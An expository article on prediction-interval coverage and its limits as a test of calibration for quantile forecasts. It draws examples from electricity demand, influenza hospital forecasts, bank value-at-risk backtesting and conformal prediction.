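# Prediction-interval coverage as a test of calibration for quantile forecasts

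## Quantile forecasts, prediction intervals and how coverage is counted

Prediction-interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges a forecaster issued for them. Forecasters of weather, epidemics, electricity demand and trading losses use it to check whether they have judged their uncertainty correctly. If a forecaster gives each of many ranges a 90% probability of containing the outcome, about 90% of the outcomes should fall inside them, and finding only 70% there is reason for concern. Coverage is one test of calibration, the agreement between the probabilities forecasters state and what then happens.

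### Quantiles and intervals

A quantile forecast is a predicted value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. Suppose a grid operator issues three quantile forecasts for tomorrow's peak electricity demand: 31 gigawatts at 5%, 34 at 50% and 38 at 95%. The operator is giving a 5% chance to a peak below 31 gigawatts and a 5% chance to a peak above 38. The 50% quantile is the median, so the operator considers a peak above 34 gigawatts as likely as a peak below it.

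A central prediction interval lies between two quantiles that leave equal probability outside it on each side. The range from 31 to 38 gigawatts is the operator's central 90% interval, because 5% of the forecast probability lies below it and 5% above. The 90% is the nominal level, the share of outcomes that the operator says such intervals will contain. The width is the upper limit minus the lower, here 7 gigawatts. A central interval with nominal level 1 − α runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile, so a 50% interval runs from the 25% quantile to the 75% quantile.

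A central interval leaves equal probability above and below it, but its endpoints can be at different distances from the median. The operator's interval reaches 4 gigawatts above the median and 3 below, perhaps because a cold snap can raise demand further than a mild day can lower it. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes the most common textbook method, which gives a symmetric interval. The forecaster takes a single best guess, then adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast error (about 1.64 for a 90% interval). That multiple comes from the normal distribution, and Chatfield advises forecasters to check that their errors are roughly normal. A forecaster who issues the quantiles directly does not need to assume normality.

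Chatfield explains the need for intervals with the example of a sales manager who wants a single target figure for demand. Whatever the figure, the manager still has to decide how much stock to make. Surplus stock costs money to keep, and a shortage loses sales. The grid operator must similarly weigh the risk of idle power stations against the risk of blackouts. A point forecast of 34 gigawatts is little help with this, but with a trustworthy 95% quantile, the operator knows how much capacity would suffice on nineteen days out of twenty.

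A prediction interval gives a range for one future observation, while a confidence interval gives a range for a fixed but unknown parameter, such as the long-run average of January peaks. Some authors have called both "confidence intervals". A confidence interval usually narrows towards a point as data accumulate, but a prediction interval does not, because peaks keep varying from day to day however well the operator knows the average.

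Large forecasting projects ask for many quantiles per forecast. FluSight, the influenza forecasting project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collects weekly forecasts of hospital admissions from outside teams. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, a paper from one of those teams, reports that the format for the 2024–25 season was 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for each of 53 places and three horizons. A complete weekly submission therefore has 3,657 numbers. Each set of 23 quantiles contains a median and eleven central intervals, the widest with a nominal level of 98%.

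Forecasts are much shorter in the form that reaches the public. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) said that between 4,100 and 24,000 new admissions were "likely" in the week ending February 28. The sentence with the range gives no percentage, so a reader could check later whether the true number fell within the range, but could not tell from that sentence how often such ranges should contain the true number. Without a nominal level, there is nothing to compare a count of successes with.

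### The count

To compute empirical coverage, the forecaster scores each case 1 if the outcome lies inside its interval and 0 if it lies outside, and then averages the scores. An outcome outside its interval is a miss. With $L_t$ and $U_t$ for the lower and upper limits of the interval in case $t$, $y_t$ for the outcome, and $T$ for the number of cases,

$$\text{empirical coverage} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{L_t \le y_t \le U_t\},$$

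where the symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to ten invented days from the grid operator, starting on a Monday, with all demand figures in gigawatts.

| Day | 5% quantile | 50% quantile | 95% quantile | Width | Actual peak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 31.0 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 7.0 | 35.2 | 1 |
| Tue | 30.5 | 33.5 | 37.0 | 6.5 | 32.1 | 1 |
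| Wed | 30.0 | 33.0 | 36.5 | 6.5 | 36.1 | 1 |
| Thu | 31.5 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 7.0 | 39.4 | 0 |
| Fri | 32.0 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 7.5 | 36.0 | 1 |
| Sat | 27.0 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 5.5 | 28.4 | 1 |
| Sun | 26.0 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 5.5 | 29.9 | 1 |
| Mon | 31.0 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 31.3 | 1 |
| Tue | 31.5 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 6.5 | 35.0 | 1 |
| Wed | 31.0 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 7.5 | 33.7 | 1 |

The scores add up to 9 out of 10, so empirical coverage is 90%, the same as the nominal level, though ten cases are far too few to draw a conclusion from. The one miss came on the first Thursday, when demand exceeded the upper limit by 0.9 gigawatts. If it had exceeded the limit by 20 gigawatts, the score would still have been 0 and the coverage still 90%. The first Wednesday's peak was only just inside the interval, and it scores 1, the same as Friday's, which was close to the median. The calculation does not use the median or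 the intervals' average width of 6.6 gigawatts.

This average has several names. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) calls it "prediction interval coverage probability", or PICP, while *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses "marginal coverage". Strictly, marginal coverage is the probability that an interval contains its outcome, averaged over all the circumstances in which the forecaster issues one. Empirical coverage estimates that probability from the cases at hand.

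For a fair count, the forecaster must have fixed each interval before the outcome was known. It is easy to break this rule by fitting a model to ten years of data and then counting how many of those same years' outcomes fall inside the model's intervals. Chatfield points out that errors on new data are usually larger than errors on the data used to fit the model, partly because the forecaster may have picked the wrong model and partly because the world changes. Intervals with widths based on the old errors therefore tend to be too narrow, and a count on the old data would not reveal this.

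Errors also tend to grow with the horizon, the time between forecast and outcome. Pooling forecasts for tomorrow with forecasts for next month can hide coverage that is too low for one and too high for the other, so *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* defines coverage for one fixed horizon at a time. Hospitals correct their reports for weeks, so anyone who scores influenza forecasts also has to choose which version of the data to treat as the truth.

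The nominal level applies to one outcome at a time. Chatfield gives the example of a company that computes a 95% interval for the sales of each month in the coming year. The chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%, and would be about 46% if the months were independent. Similarly, a forecaster with calibrated 90% intervals has about a 65% chance of at least one miss in ten independent cases. The operator's bad result on Thursday is therefore no sign of a fault. Calibrated 90% intervals miss about 10% of the time, and a forecaster whose 90% intervals never missed in a thousand cases would have overstated the uncertainty.

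### Coverage as one consequence of calibration

Informally, a forecaster is calibrated when the outcomes look like random draws from the distributions that the forecaster issued. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, describe the ideal in nearly those words, as outcomes "indistinguishable from random draws" from the forecast distributions. (The idea has several formal versions of different strength, which need a section of their own.)

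*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes a model in which nature chooses a probability distribution each day and draws one outcome from it. The forecaster, who knows at most as much as nature, also names a distribution, and ideally the two agree every day. But we see only the outcome, never nature's distribution, and a single outcome can hardly refute a forecast distribution. For example, the operator's forecast for Thursday gave a 5% chance to a peak above 38.5 gigawatts, so the actual peak of 39.4 was unlikely but not impossible. Testing the forecasts therefore requires pooling many days and looking for a regularity that ought to appear across them.

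Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If Monday's outcome is a draw from Monday's forecast distribution, then by definition it has a 5% chance of landing below the 5% quantile and a 5% chance of landing above the 95% quantile, which leaves a 90% chance of landing between them. The same holds on every other day. A calibrated forecaster's coverage should therefore settle near the nominal 90% as the days accumulate, even though the intervals move and change width.

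Calibration implies correct coverage of the 90% interval, along with much else. If outcomes behave like draws from the forecasts, half of them should fall inside the central 50% intervals and a twentieth below the 5% quantiles. Similar statements should hold for subsets of the data, such as winter days or the days after a sudden rise in demand. The coverage of one interval is a single average, which reflects only one of these many requirements.

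Interval coverage at one nominal level does little to determine coverage at the others, as influenza forecasts show. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, scored the ensemble that CDC issues, which is the unweighted median of the submitted forecasts. In the 2024–25 season, its national 95% intervals contained 91.7% of the outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 70.2%. Following common usage, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, call forecasts overconfident when their intervals are too narrow and cover too little, and underconfident or conservative when they are too wide and cover too much. By these definitions, the same forecasts for the same weeks leaned towards overconfidence at the 95% level and were clearly conservative at the 50% level, so coverage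 should always be reported with its nominal level.

### Who reports coverage

National weather centres, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and large forecasting competitions issue or ask for prediction intervals (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025, *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*). Epidemic hubs perhaps count coverage most regularly. Frutos and colleagues report the coverage of 50% and 95% intervals over three influenza seasons. Coverage of the CDC ensemble's 95% national intervals rose from 80.8% in 2022–23 to 90.7% the following season. The practice has also spread to tests of language models as forecasters, such as *QuantSightBench* (2026), which reports the coverage of each model's intervals.

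The best-known example in weather forecasting is a region on a map rather than an interval on a line. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the forecast path of a storm's centre, using circles just large enough to hold two-thirds of its own track errors over the previous five years, so the nominal level is in effect two-thirds. The past errors match that level by construction, so checking whether the next season's storms do requires a new count. During 2026 the centre has also tried out a cone that uses the 90th percentile of the errors instead of the 67th, as Rhome (2026) announced in *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics*.

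Regulators require banks to count how often their losses exceed their value-at-risk. A bank's value-at-risk is an estimate of how much it could lose over a given period at a stated level of confidence, which amounts to a single quantile forecast of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes the supervisory rules for checking it, which compare the percentage of outcomes within the risk measure with 99%. An outcome outside the measure is called an "exception", and a correct 99% measure should produce two or three in 250 observations. The BIS table places a bank with up to four exceptions in a green zone, one with five to nine in an amber zone and one with ten or more in a red zone. A multiplier in the capital requirement rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red.

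*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* attributes the popularity of coverage to how easy it is to compute and interpret. Coverage also has no units, so an evaluator can pool forecasts for California and Wyoming without the larger state dominating the result. The evaluator needs only the intervals and the outcomes, not knowledge of the model that produced the forecasts. Coverage also has a target, which is the nominal level of the intervals. Coverage of 70% is clearly too low for intervals with a nominal level of 90%, whereas an average error of 2 gigawatts may be good or bad, depending on how hard demand is to predict.

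Coverage that matches the nominal level is harder to interpret than coverage that misses it. If the grid operator checks several years of day-ahead forecasts and finds that the 90% intervals contained about 90% of the outcomes, the operator still has to work out what that shows about the forecasts.

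## What a match between observed and nominal coverage can show

When 90% intervals contain about 90% of the outcomes, forecasters usually conclude that the forecasts are calibrated. For example, *Adapting Pairs Trading to Gambling Markets* (2026), which applies a stock-trading technique to bets on the US presidential election, reports 95.2% coverage for its 95% prediction intervals. It treats this, together with a plot of coverage at other levels, as evidence of good calibration. Machine learning researchers often define calibration in terms of coverage. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, describes correct coverage at every nominal level as the field's "working definition of calibration". Researchers can define the word that way, but the property is much weaker than the ideal of outcomes that look like draws from the forecasts.

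### The argument and its gap

Written out for the grid operator's 90% intervals, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the forecasts are calibrated, the intervals contain the outcome with probability 90%.
2. These intervals contain the outcome with probability 90%.
3. Therefore the forecasts are calibrated.

Calibrated forecasts should have matching observed and nominal coverage in the long run, but inferring calibration from a match is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, if peak demand always lies between 20 and 45 gigawatts, a forecaster who knows only this can issue a range of 0 to 100 gigawatts on nine days and 0 to 1 on the tenth, labelling each a 90% interval. Demand always falls inside the first range and never inside the second, so coverage is exactly 90% over every ten days even though none of the intervals has a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

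*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) constructs a forecaster with correct coverage at every level and worthless statements of uncertainty. Each outcome $y$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The forecaster draws a number $z$ from the same distribution, independently of the outcome, and issues a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred on zero with scale $|z|$. The ratio $y/|z|$ has a standard Cauchy distribution, so the outcome falls below each forecast quantile at exactly the stated rate. The central 90% interval is about $\pm 6.3\,|z|$. When $z$ is 1, the interval is almost certain to contain the outcome, and when $z$ is 0.01, it has about a 5% chance. The width is random and unrelated to the outcome, but counting coverage over all cases would not reveal this at any level, with any amount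 of data.

The second premise raises a separate problem because it concerns a probability, and the operator has only a count. More data will help the operator estimate that probability more accurately, but will not help justify the inference from correct coverage to calibration.

A match is evidence of calibration to the extent that a miscalibrated forecast would probably have failed the check. It multiplies the odds of calibration over a particular kind of miscalibration by the probability of a match if the forecasts are calibrated, divided by the probability of a match if they are miscalibrated in that way. Calibrated 90% intervals have only a 13% chance of exactly 90 hits in 100 independent cases, while the forecaster with the absurd ranges gets 90 every time, so an exact match favours the absurd ranges over calibration. Coverage is more useful for distinguishing calibrated forecasts from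 those whose true coverage differs from 90%, and how useful it is depends on the number of cases.

### Sampling error and power

If each of $n$ independent cases has probability $c$ of a hit, the standard error of empirical coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

For 90% intervals, the standard error of observed coverage is 3 percentage points with 100 cases and about 0.95 points with 1,000. A calibrated forecaster's coverage over 100 cases will therefore usually lie between 84% and 96%. Valentin simulated a perfectly calibrated model with ten cases per run, and by chance it looked overconfident in some runs and conservative in others.

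Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a formal test of the count that became a standard check on value-at-risk measures. Let $\alpha$ be the stated miss rate, $x$ the number of misses and $\hat\alpha = x/n$ the observed miss rate. The test statistic is

$$LR = 2\log\left[\left(\frac{1-\hat\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{n-x}\left(\frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{x}\right].$$

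The quantity in square brackets is the probability of the observed hits and misses under the observed miss rate, divided by their probability under the stated rate. The statistic is zero when the two rates agree and grows as they move apart in either direction. If the stated rate is right and the cases are independent and numerous, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects the forecasts when the statistic exceeds 3.84 (Lopez, 1999, *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*).

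For 90% intervals and 100 cases, any result from 84 to 95 hits passes. The statistic is 3.45 at 84 hits and 3.34 at 95, but it rises to 4.60 at 83 hits and 5.06 at 96, which both fail. With 1,000 cases, the passing range is 881 to 918 hits. The table shows how often forecasters with different true coverage would pass, assuming independent cases.

| True coverage of the "90%" intervals | Chance of passing with 100 cases | Chance of passing with 1,000 cases |
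|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 95% |
| 88% | 91% | 49% |
| 85% | 67% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 19% | below 0.1% |

With 100 cases, 90% intervals that miss 15% of outcomes instead of 10% still pass a coverage test about two times in three. A pass multiplies the odds that true coverage is 90% rather than 85% by only about 1.4, so an evaluator who considered the two equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of 90% coverage at 59%. With 1,000 cases, a pass multiplies those odds by more than 300, but it does little to rule out true coverage of 88%.

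A test's power is the chance that it rejects a wrong forecast. Tests of value-at-risk measures often have low power because losses rarely exceed a 99% limit. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) reports Kupiec's figures for a bank that gives supervisors its 97% limit instead of the required 99% limit, so that losses exceed it three times as often as they should. If profits and losses are normally distributed, the bank's capital charge is about 20% too small. The test has a 65% chance of detecting the wrong limit with one year of daily data and about a 90% chance with two, but waiting for the second year means the supervisor learns of the problem later.

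Lopez simulated several tests of value-at-risk models, including one based on the count of misses, in 1,000 runs of 500 days of returns each. For most of the wrong models, the chance of rejection was below 75%, and often below 50%. A model that is not rejected may be called "acceptably accurate", but with samples of this size, it often passes only because there are too few data to detect its fault.

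In the CDC ensemble's national influenza forecasts for 2024–25, coverage was 3.3 points too low at the 95% level and about 20 points too high at the 50% level. Even if the season's forecasts were as informative as 100 independent cases, the standard errors of coverage would be 2.2 points at the 95% level and 5 points at the 50% level. Chance could easily explain the shortfall, but it is much harder to attribute the excess to chance.

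Testing coverage at many nominal levels raises the chance of a false alarm. Valentin calculates that ten independent tests at the 5% significance level would reject a perfectly calibrated model about 40% of the time. The figure is somewhat lower for nested intervals, because their tests share the same outcomes. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This reduces false alarms but also makes each test less likely to detect real miscalibration.

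### Dependent cases

The standard error above assumes that hits are independent across cases, but forecast data often violate this assumption. If an operator issues a forecast each day for the peak two weeks later, Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts share thirteen days of unforeseen weather, and the same cold snap can make both miss. Similarly, an early influenza wave can make forecasts for many states miss in the same week.

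For cases in a sequence, let $\rho$ be the correlation between one case's score (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss) and the next. If the correlation fades geometrically, to $\rho^2$ two cases apart and $\rho^3$ three apart, then in a long sequence the variance of empirical coverage is larger than the independent formula implies by a factor of about

$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by this factor. With $\rho = 0.5$ the factor is 3, so 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 333 independent ones, and the standard error for 90% intervals rises from 0.95 to 1.64 percentage points. Correlation across places can reduce the effective sample size more, because every place can be correlated with every other. If the scores of every pair of FluSight's 53 places had a correlation of only 0.1, one week's 53 scores would be equivalent to between eight and nine independent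 ones.

An evaluator who ignores positive dependence will reject too many calibrated forecasts, because their coverage varies more around 90% than the formula allows, and will also read too much into a match. Valentin considers dependence over time typically weak enough for the usual tests to remain valid. That is reasonable for a good forecaster predicting one step ahead, who already knows whether yesterday's interval missed and can adjust. Runs of misses in such forecasts are a fault in themselves and have their own tests. Valentin's view is less reasonable for overlapping horizons, where even an ideal forecaster's misses are correlated. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, therefore allow for serial correlation in plots of observed against nominal frequencies.

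### Intervals that match by construction

A large independent sample is of little use if coverage would have matched the nominal level regardless of forecast quality. In the simplest case, an operator finds coverage of 84% over the past year, widens every interval by the same proportion until coverage reaches 90%, and then reports 90% coverage for that year. The adjustment produced the match, and it could have done so for nearly any set of intervals.

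More elaborate corrections have the same weakness. Levi and colleagues examined a common method that compares stated with observed frequencies on a set of past cases, then relabels the quantiles so that the two agree. Observed frequencies can only rise as the stated ones rise, so the method can always fit those cases perfectly. To demonstrate the weakness, they generated 50,000 cases in which the true standard deviation varied between 0.1 and 1, and gave a neural network's predictions random standard deviations unrelated to the true ones. The forecasts still counted as calibrated after relabelling.

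For safety-critical systems, Valentin recommends inflating the forecast variances until a test for overconfidence no longer rejects them. This is a sensible safety measure, because overstating a robot's uncertainty near a cliff edge does less harm than understating it. But once an engineer has widened the intervals until they pass, passing on the same data no longer tests whether they are calibrated.

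Fresh data would make the check a real one for the operator with the widened intervals: coverage could fall short if the past year had been unusual. There is, however, a popular method, split conformal prediction, that secures correct marginal coverage on new data too, under one assumption about the data and none about the model. It works as follows:

1. The forecaster divides past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set, and fits any model to the training set.
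2. For each of the $n$ calibration cases, the forecaster computes the absolute error, the distance between prediction and outcome.
3. The forecaster sorts these errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up to a whole number.
4. For each new case, the interval is the model's prediction plus or minus the chosen error.

With 99 calibration cases and a nominal level of 90%, the forecaster picks the 90th smallest error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 2.8 gigawatts, every new interval extends 2.8 gigawatts above and below the prediction.

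The assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, sets out the proof, which uses ranks. If 99 calibration cases and a new case are exchangeable and no two of their errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, in which case the interval contains the outcome. For other sample sizes, the probability lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

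The proof does not require a good model. Suppose the operator's model predicts a peak of 0 gigawatts every day. Its errors are then the peaks, and if the 90th smallest is 37.5, each interval runs from −37.5 to 37.5 gigawatts. With exchangeable days, these intervals have 90% marginal coverage, the same as those of an excellent model. With very few calibration cases, the guarantee becomes trivial. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the cut-off can be infinite, in which case the set includes every possible value. For 90% intervals, this happens with eight or fewer calibration cases.

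The same steps apply to quantile forecasts, except that the forecaster replaces the absolute error with the distance from the outcome to the nearest limit of the original interval, counted as negative if the outcome lies inside. The forecaster then moves both limits outward by the chosen distance, or inward if it is negative. The adjusted interval has the same guarantee however badly the original quantiles performed.

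Marques proves the stronger result that, for exchangeable cases without ties, the whole probability distribution of empirical coverage on new cases depends only on the nominal level, the number of calibration cases and the number of new cases. Any coverage an evaluator could observe is therefore as probable with the useless model as with the excellent one, so observing it does not change the odds between them, even after a million cases.

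Even with the guarantee, an unlucky calibration set can move long-run coverage, meaning coverage over endless new cases, away from 90%. With 99 calibration cases, long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 points around 90%, because all the intervals depend on the same chosen error. According to Marques, the forecaster needs 3,448 calibration cases for a 95% chance that long-run coverage is within one point of 90%. A mismatch may thus reflect a small calibration set, again without giving the evaluator any information about the model.

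A match on real data can still provide evidence about the exchangeability assumption. Demand has trends and seasons, so the errors of last summer and this winter are not exchangeable. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that for some dependent data the guarantee holds at a level slightly below the nominal one. If coverage stays near 90% through the winter, the operator has some evidence that errors from the calibration period were a fair guide to the new ones. (Adaptive conformal inference, which widens the intervals after each miss and narrows them after each hit, does not require this.) The guarantee concerns only average coverage over all cases. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) points out that no method can guarantee exact coverage in every circumstance without further assumptions.

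### What coverage can establish

Calibrated forecasts have nominal coverage, so forecasts without it are not calibrated. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise states that a systematic difference between empirical and nominal coverage indicates miscalibration, but that a successful coverage test does not show that the model is correct.

A large mismatch is strong evidence of miscalibration. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) reports that the 95% intervals of DeepNPTS, a neural-network forecaster, contained only about 66% of the outcomes. DeepNPTS scored competitively on a measure of overall accuracy, so comparing forecasters on that measure alone could have missed the fault. An electricity company that relied on demand staying within such intervals would be wrong about one time in three instead of one in twenty.

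A serious mismatch can also look small. Gordy and McNeil (2018), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, cite a count by Pérignon and colleagues in which Canadian banks' trading losses exceeded the 99% limit twice in 7,354 observations from 1999 to 2005. Coverage was 99.97%, less than one percentage point above the nominal level, but accurate limits would have led to about 74 misses. The gap is more than eight standard errors under independence. The banks were greatly overstating their risk. At levels as high as 99%, such errors are much easier to see by comparing expected with observed misses than by comparing percentages.

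Very large samples create the reverse problem. With 100,000 independent cases, the standard error for 90% intervals is under 0.1 points, so a forecast with true coverage of 89.5% will almost certainly fail the test. That forecast is not perfectly calibrated, but few users would care about half a point. Valentin therefore suggests choosing a tolerance in advance, typically between 1 and 5 points, and rejecting only forecasts whose coverage appears to fall outside it.

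Allen and colleagues call checks of average coverage "relatively weak", but allow that average calibration could serve as a minimum requirement for reliable forecasts. They also identify a case in which average calibration implies a much stronger property, auto-calibration. A forecast is auto-calibrated if, among all cases with the same forecast, outcomes occur at the forecast rates. Checking this normally requires grouping the cases by forecast and testing each group, and most groups would be tiny. But if an operator issues the same interval every day, say 27 to 39 gigawatts, all the days belong to one group, so the group average is the overall average. For a constant interval and a continuous outcome, average calibration and auto-calibration are therefore the same. Both require 5% of outcomes to fall below 27 gigawatts and 5% above 39, so the operator still has to count the misses on each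 side separately.

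## Coverage of an interval and calibration of its two quantiles

A 90% interval can miss 10% of outcomes, as it should, and still have most of the misses on one side. Suppose the outcome has a standard normal distribution and a forecaster issues −1.34 as the 5% quantile and 2.33 as the 95% quantile. About 9% of outcomes fall below the interval and 1% above it, so coverage is correct at 90%, but both quantiles are too high. The correct values are −1.645 and 1.645.

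Coverage does not reveal the fault because it equals the share of outcomes up to the upper limit minus the share below the lower limit. Here that is 99% − 9% instead of 95% − 5%. Both shares are four points too high, so the errors cancel. A lower limit of −1.28 with no upper limit would also have 90% coverage.

The interval is 3.67 wide, against 3.29 for the correct one, because the central interval is the shortest with its coverage when the outcome is normal. But the greater harm may be to someone who uses only one limit. Suppose the outcome is tomorrow's wind power, measured in standard deviations from its average, and a planner treats the lower quantile as the output to rely on. The planner expects output to fall below that level on about 18 days a year, but it does so on about 33. Another planner, who uses the upper quantile to prepare for surplus power, pays for protection that is needed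 on fewer than four days a year.

Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, describe an investor who mainly fears large losses and a clinician who watches a surgical patient for dangerous spikes in blood pressure. A guarantee of 90% coverage does not limit how many of the misses fall on the side that matters to them. Such users may even want unequal tails, which is fine if the forecaster labels each endpoint with the correct quantile level. For example, −1.34 and 2.33 are both accurate as forecasts of the 9% and 99% quantiles.

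Misses are likely to fall mostly on one side when a forecaster puts symmetric intervals around predictions of a skewed outcome. Suppose waiting times average one hour and follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones increasingly rare. A forecaster who always predicts one hour needs a margin of 1.30 hours for 90% coverage, so the interval runs from −0.30 to 2.30 hours. Waits can't be negative, so all the misses are above 2.30 hours, where 10% of cases fall instead of 5%.

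Split conformal prediction with absolute errors produces symmetric intervals of this kind. Cuonzo and Deliu address this by calibrating each limit separately. With 99 calibration cases and 5% allowed on each side, the forecaster records how far each outcome lay above a provisional upper limit (a negative number if it lay below), then adds the 95th smallest of these numbers to the limit. The forecaster adjusts the lower limit in the same way, but in the other direction. If the cases are exchangeable, the chance of a miss is at most 5% on each side, so coverage is at least 90%.

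### Counting below each quantile

Allen and colleagues define unconditional calibration of a central interval by what happens on each side of it. For a continuous outcome $Y$ and an interval from $L$ to $U$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$, they require

$$P(Y<L) = P(Y>U) = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

Correct coverage follows from these two conditions, but they do not follow from correct coverage.

To check the quantiles, an evaluator only has to report the share of outcomes below each one. In the grid operator's ten days of forecasts, none of the peaks fell below the 5% quantile, four fell below the median and nine fell below the 95% quantile. Over a longer period, such counts can expose a large imbalance. Suppose 90% intervals miss ten times in 100 independent cases, with nine of the misses on the same side. Observed coverage is exactly 90%, but if the quantiles were correct, ten misses would split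 at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time.

Checking central intervals at many nominal levels may not expose the imbalance. Suppose the forecaster in the first example issues a full normal distribution with 5% and 95% quantiles of −1.34 and 2.33. Its mean is about 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 1.12.

| Stated level | Quantile forecast | Share of outcomes below it |
|---|---|---|
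| 5% | −1.34 | 9% |
| 25% | −0.26 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 69% |
| 75% | 1.25 | 89% |
| 95% | 2.33 | 99% |

The central 50% interval, from −0.26 to 1.25, contains about 50% of the outcomes, and coverage at every other level is also within half a percentage point of nominal. Yet 69% of outcomes fall below the forecast median. A forecaster could easily arrive at this distribution by predicting half a standard deviation too high and setting the spread to the root mean square of past errors, which is $\sqrt{1+0.5^2}\approx 1.12$. The bias makes the past errors larger, which widens the intervals enough to bring coverage back to about its nominal level.

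Bosse and colleagues put two plots side by side in their guide to scoringutils, an R package for evaluating forecasts. One shows interval coverage against the nominal level, and the forecaster above would follow its diagonal almost perfectly. The other shows quantile coverage, the share of outcomes below each quantile, against the stated level. The forecaster's line would lie above the diagonal throughout this second plot, a sign that the forecasts are too high. Forecasts that are merely too wide produce a line below the diagonal for quantiles under the median and above it for the rest.

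The scoringutils function for this check, *get_coverage*, returns both interval and quantile coverage. It is still easy to look at only one, because *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025) describes interval coverage among the metrics for quantile forecasts but puts quantile coverage in a list of "additional metrics" at the end. The main list does include a measure of bias, which runs from −1 for forecasts far too low to 1 for forecasts far too high. Its average would be about 0.26 for the forecaster above and zero for an unbiased forecaster.

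### Counts and other outcomes with ties

Many outcomes are counts, and a count can equal a quantile forecast exactly. Allen and colleagues' full definition allows for this with inequalities:

$$P(Y<L)\le\frac{\alpha}{2}\le P(Y\le L), \qquad P(Y>U)\le\frac{\alpha}{2}\le P(Y\ge U).$$

The stated tail probability must lie between the probability that the outcome falls strictly outside the limit and the probability that it falls on or outside it. For a continuous outcome, these two probabilities are equal, so the inequalities reduce to the earlier conditions.

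Suppose a rural hospital admits an average of two influenza patients a day, and the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The hospital admits no influenza patients on 13.5% of days, at most four on 94.7% and at most five on 98.3%. The 5% quantile is therefore 0, because the probability of no admissions already exceeds 5%. The 95% quantile is 5, because the probability of at most four admissions is just under 95%. The correct central 90% interval therefore runs from 0 to 5 and covers 98.3% of days.

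No other interval would cover exactly 90% either. The nearest coverage above 90% is 94.7%, for the range from 0 to 4, and the nearest below is 86.5%, for one patient or more. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) notes that exact coverage may be impossible for a discrete outcome, whatever method the forecaster uses.

The interval from 0 to 5 satisfies the inequalities. On the lower side, 5% lies between 0% and 13.5%, and on the upper side, between 1.7% (six or more patients) and 5.3% (five or more). An interval from 0 to 6 fails because the hospital admits six or more patients on only 1.7% of days. Many statisticians handle ties by requiring only that coverage be at least 90%, but that rule would accept 0 to 6 and even 0 to 1,000. Allen and colleagues' version limits how wide a calibrated interval can be.

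The same surplus coverage occurs with real counts. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) forecasts weekly disease counts in individual prefectures. Its model gives a count of zero an average probability of 45.6%, very close to the observed frequency of 45.1%, but its central intervals cover more than their nominal level at every horizon from one to four weeks, largely because they have to end at whole numbers. For national totals, the model's 95% intervals covered only 81% to 92% of weeks, depending on the disease. Whole-number endpoints do not explain the 70.2% coverage of the CDC ensemble's national 50% intervals, since one admission more or less hardly matters among thousands.

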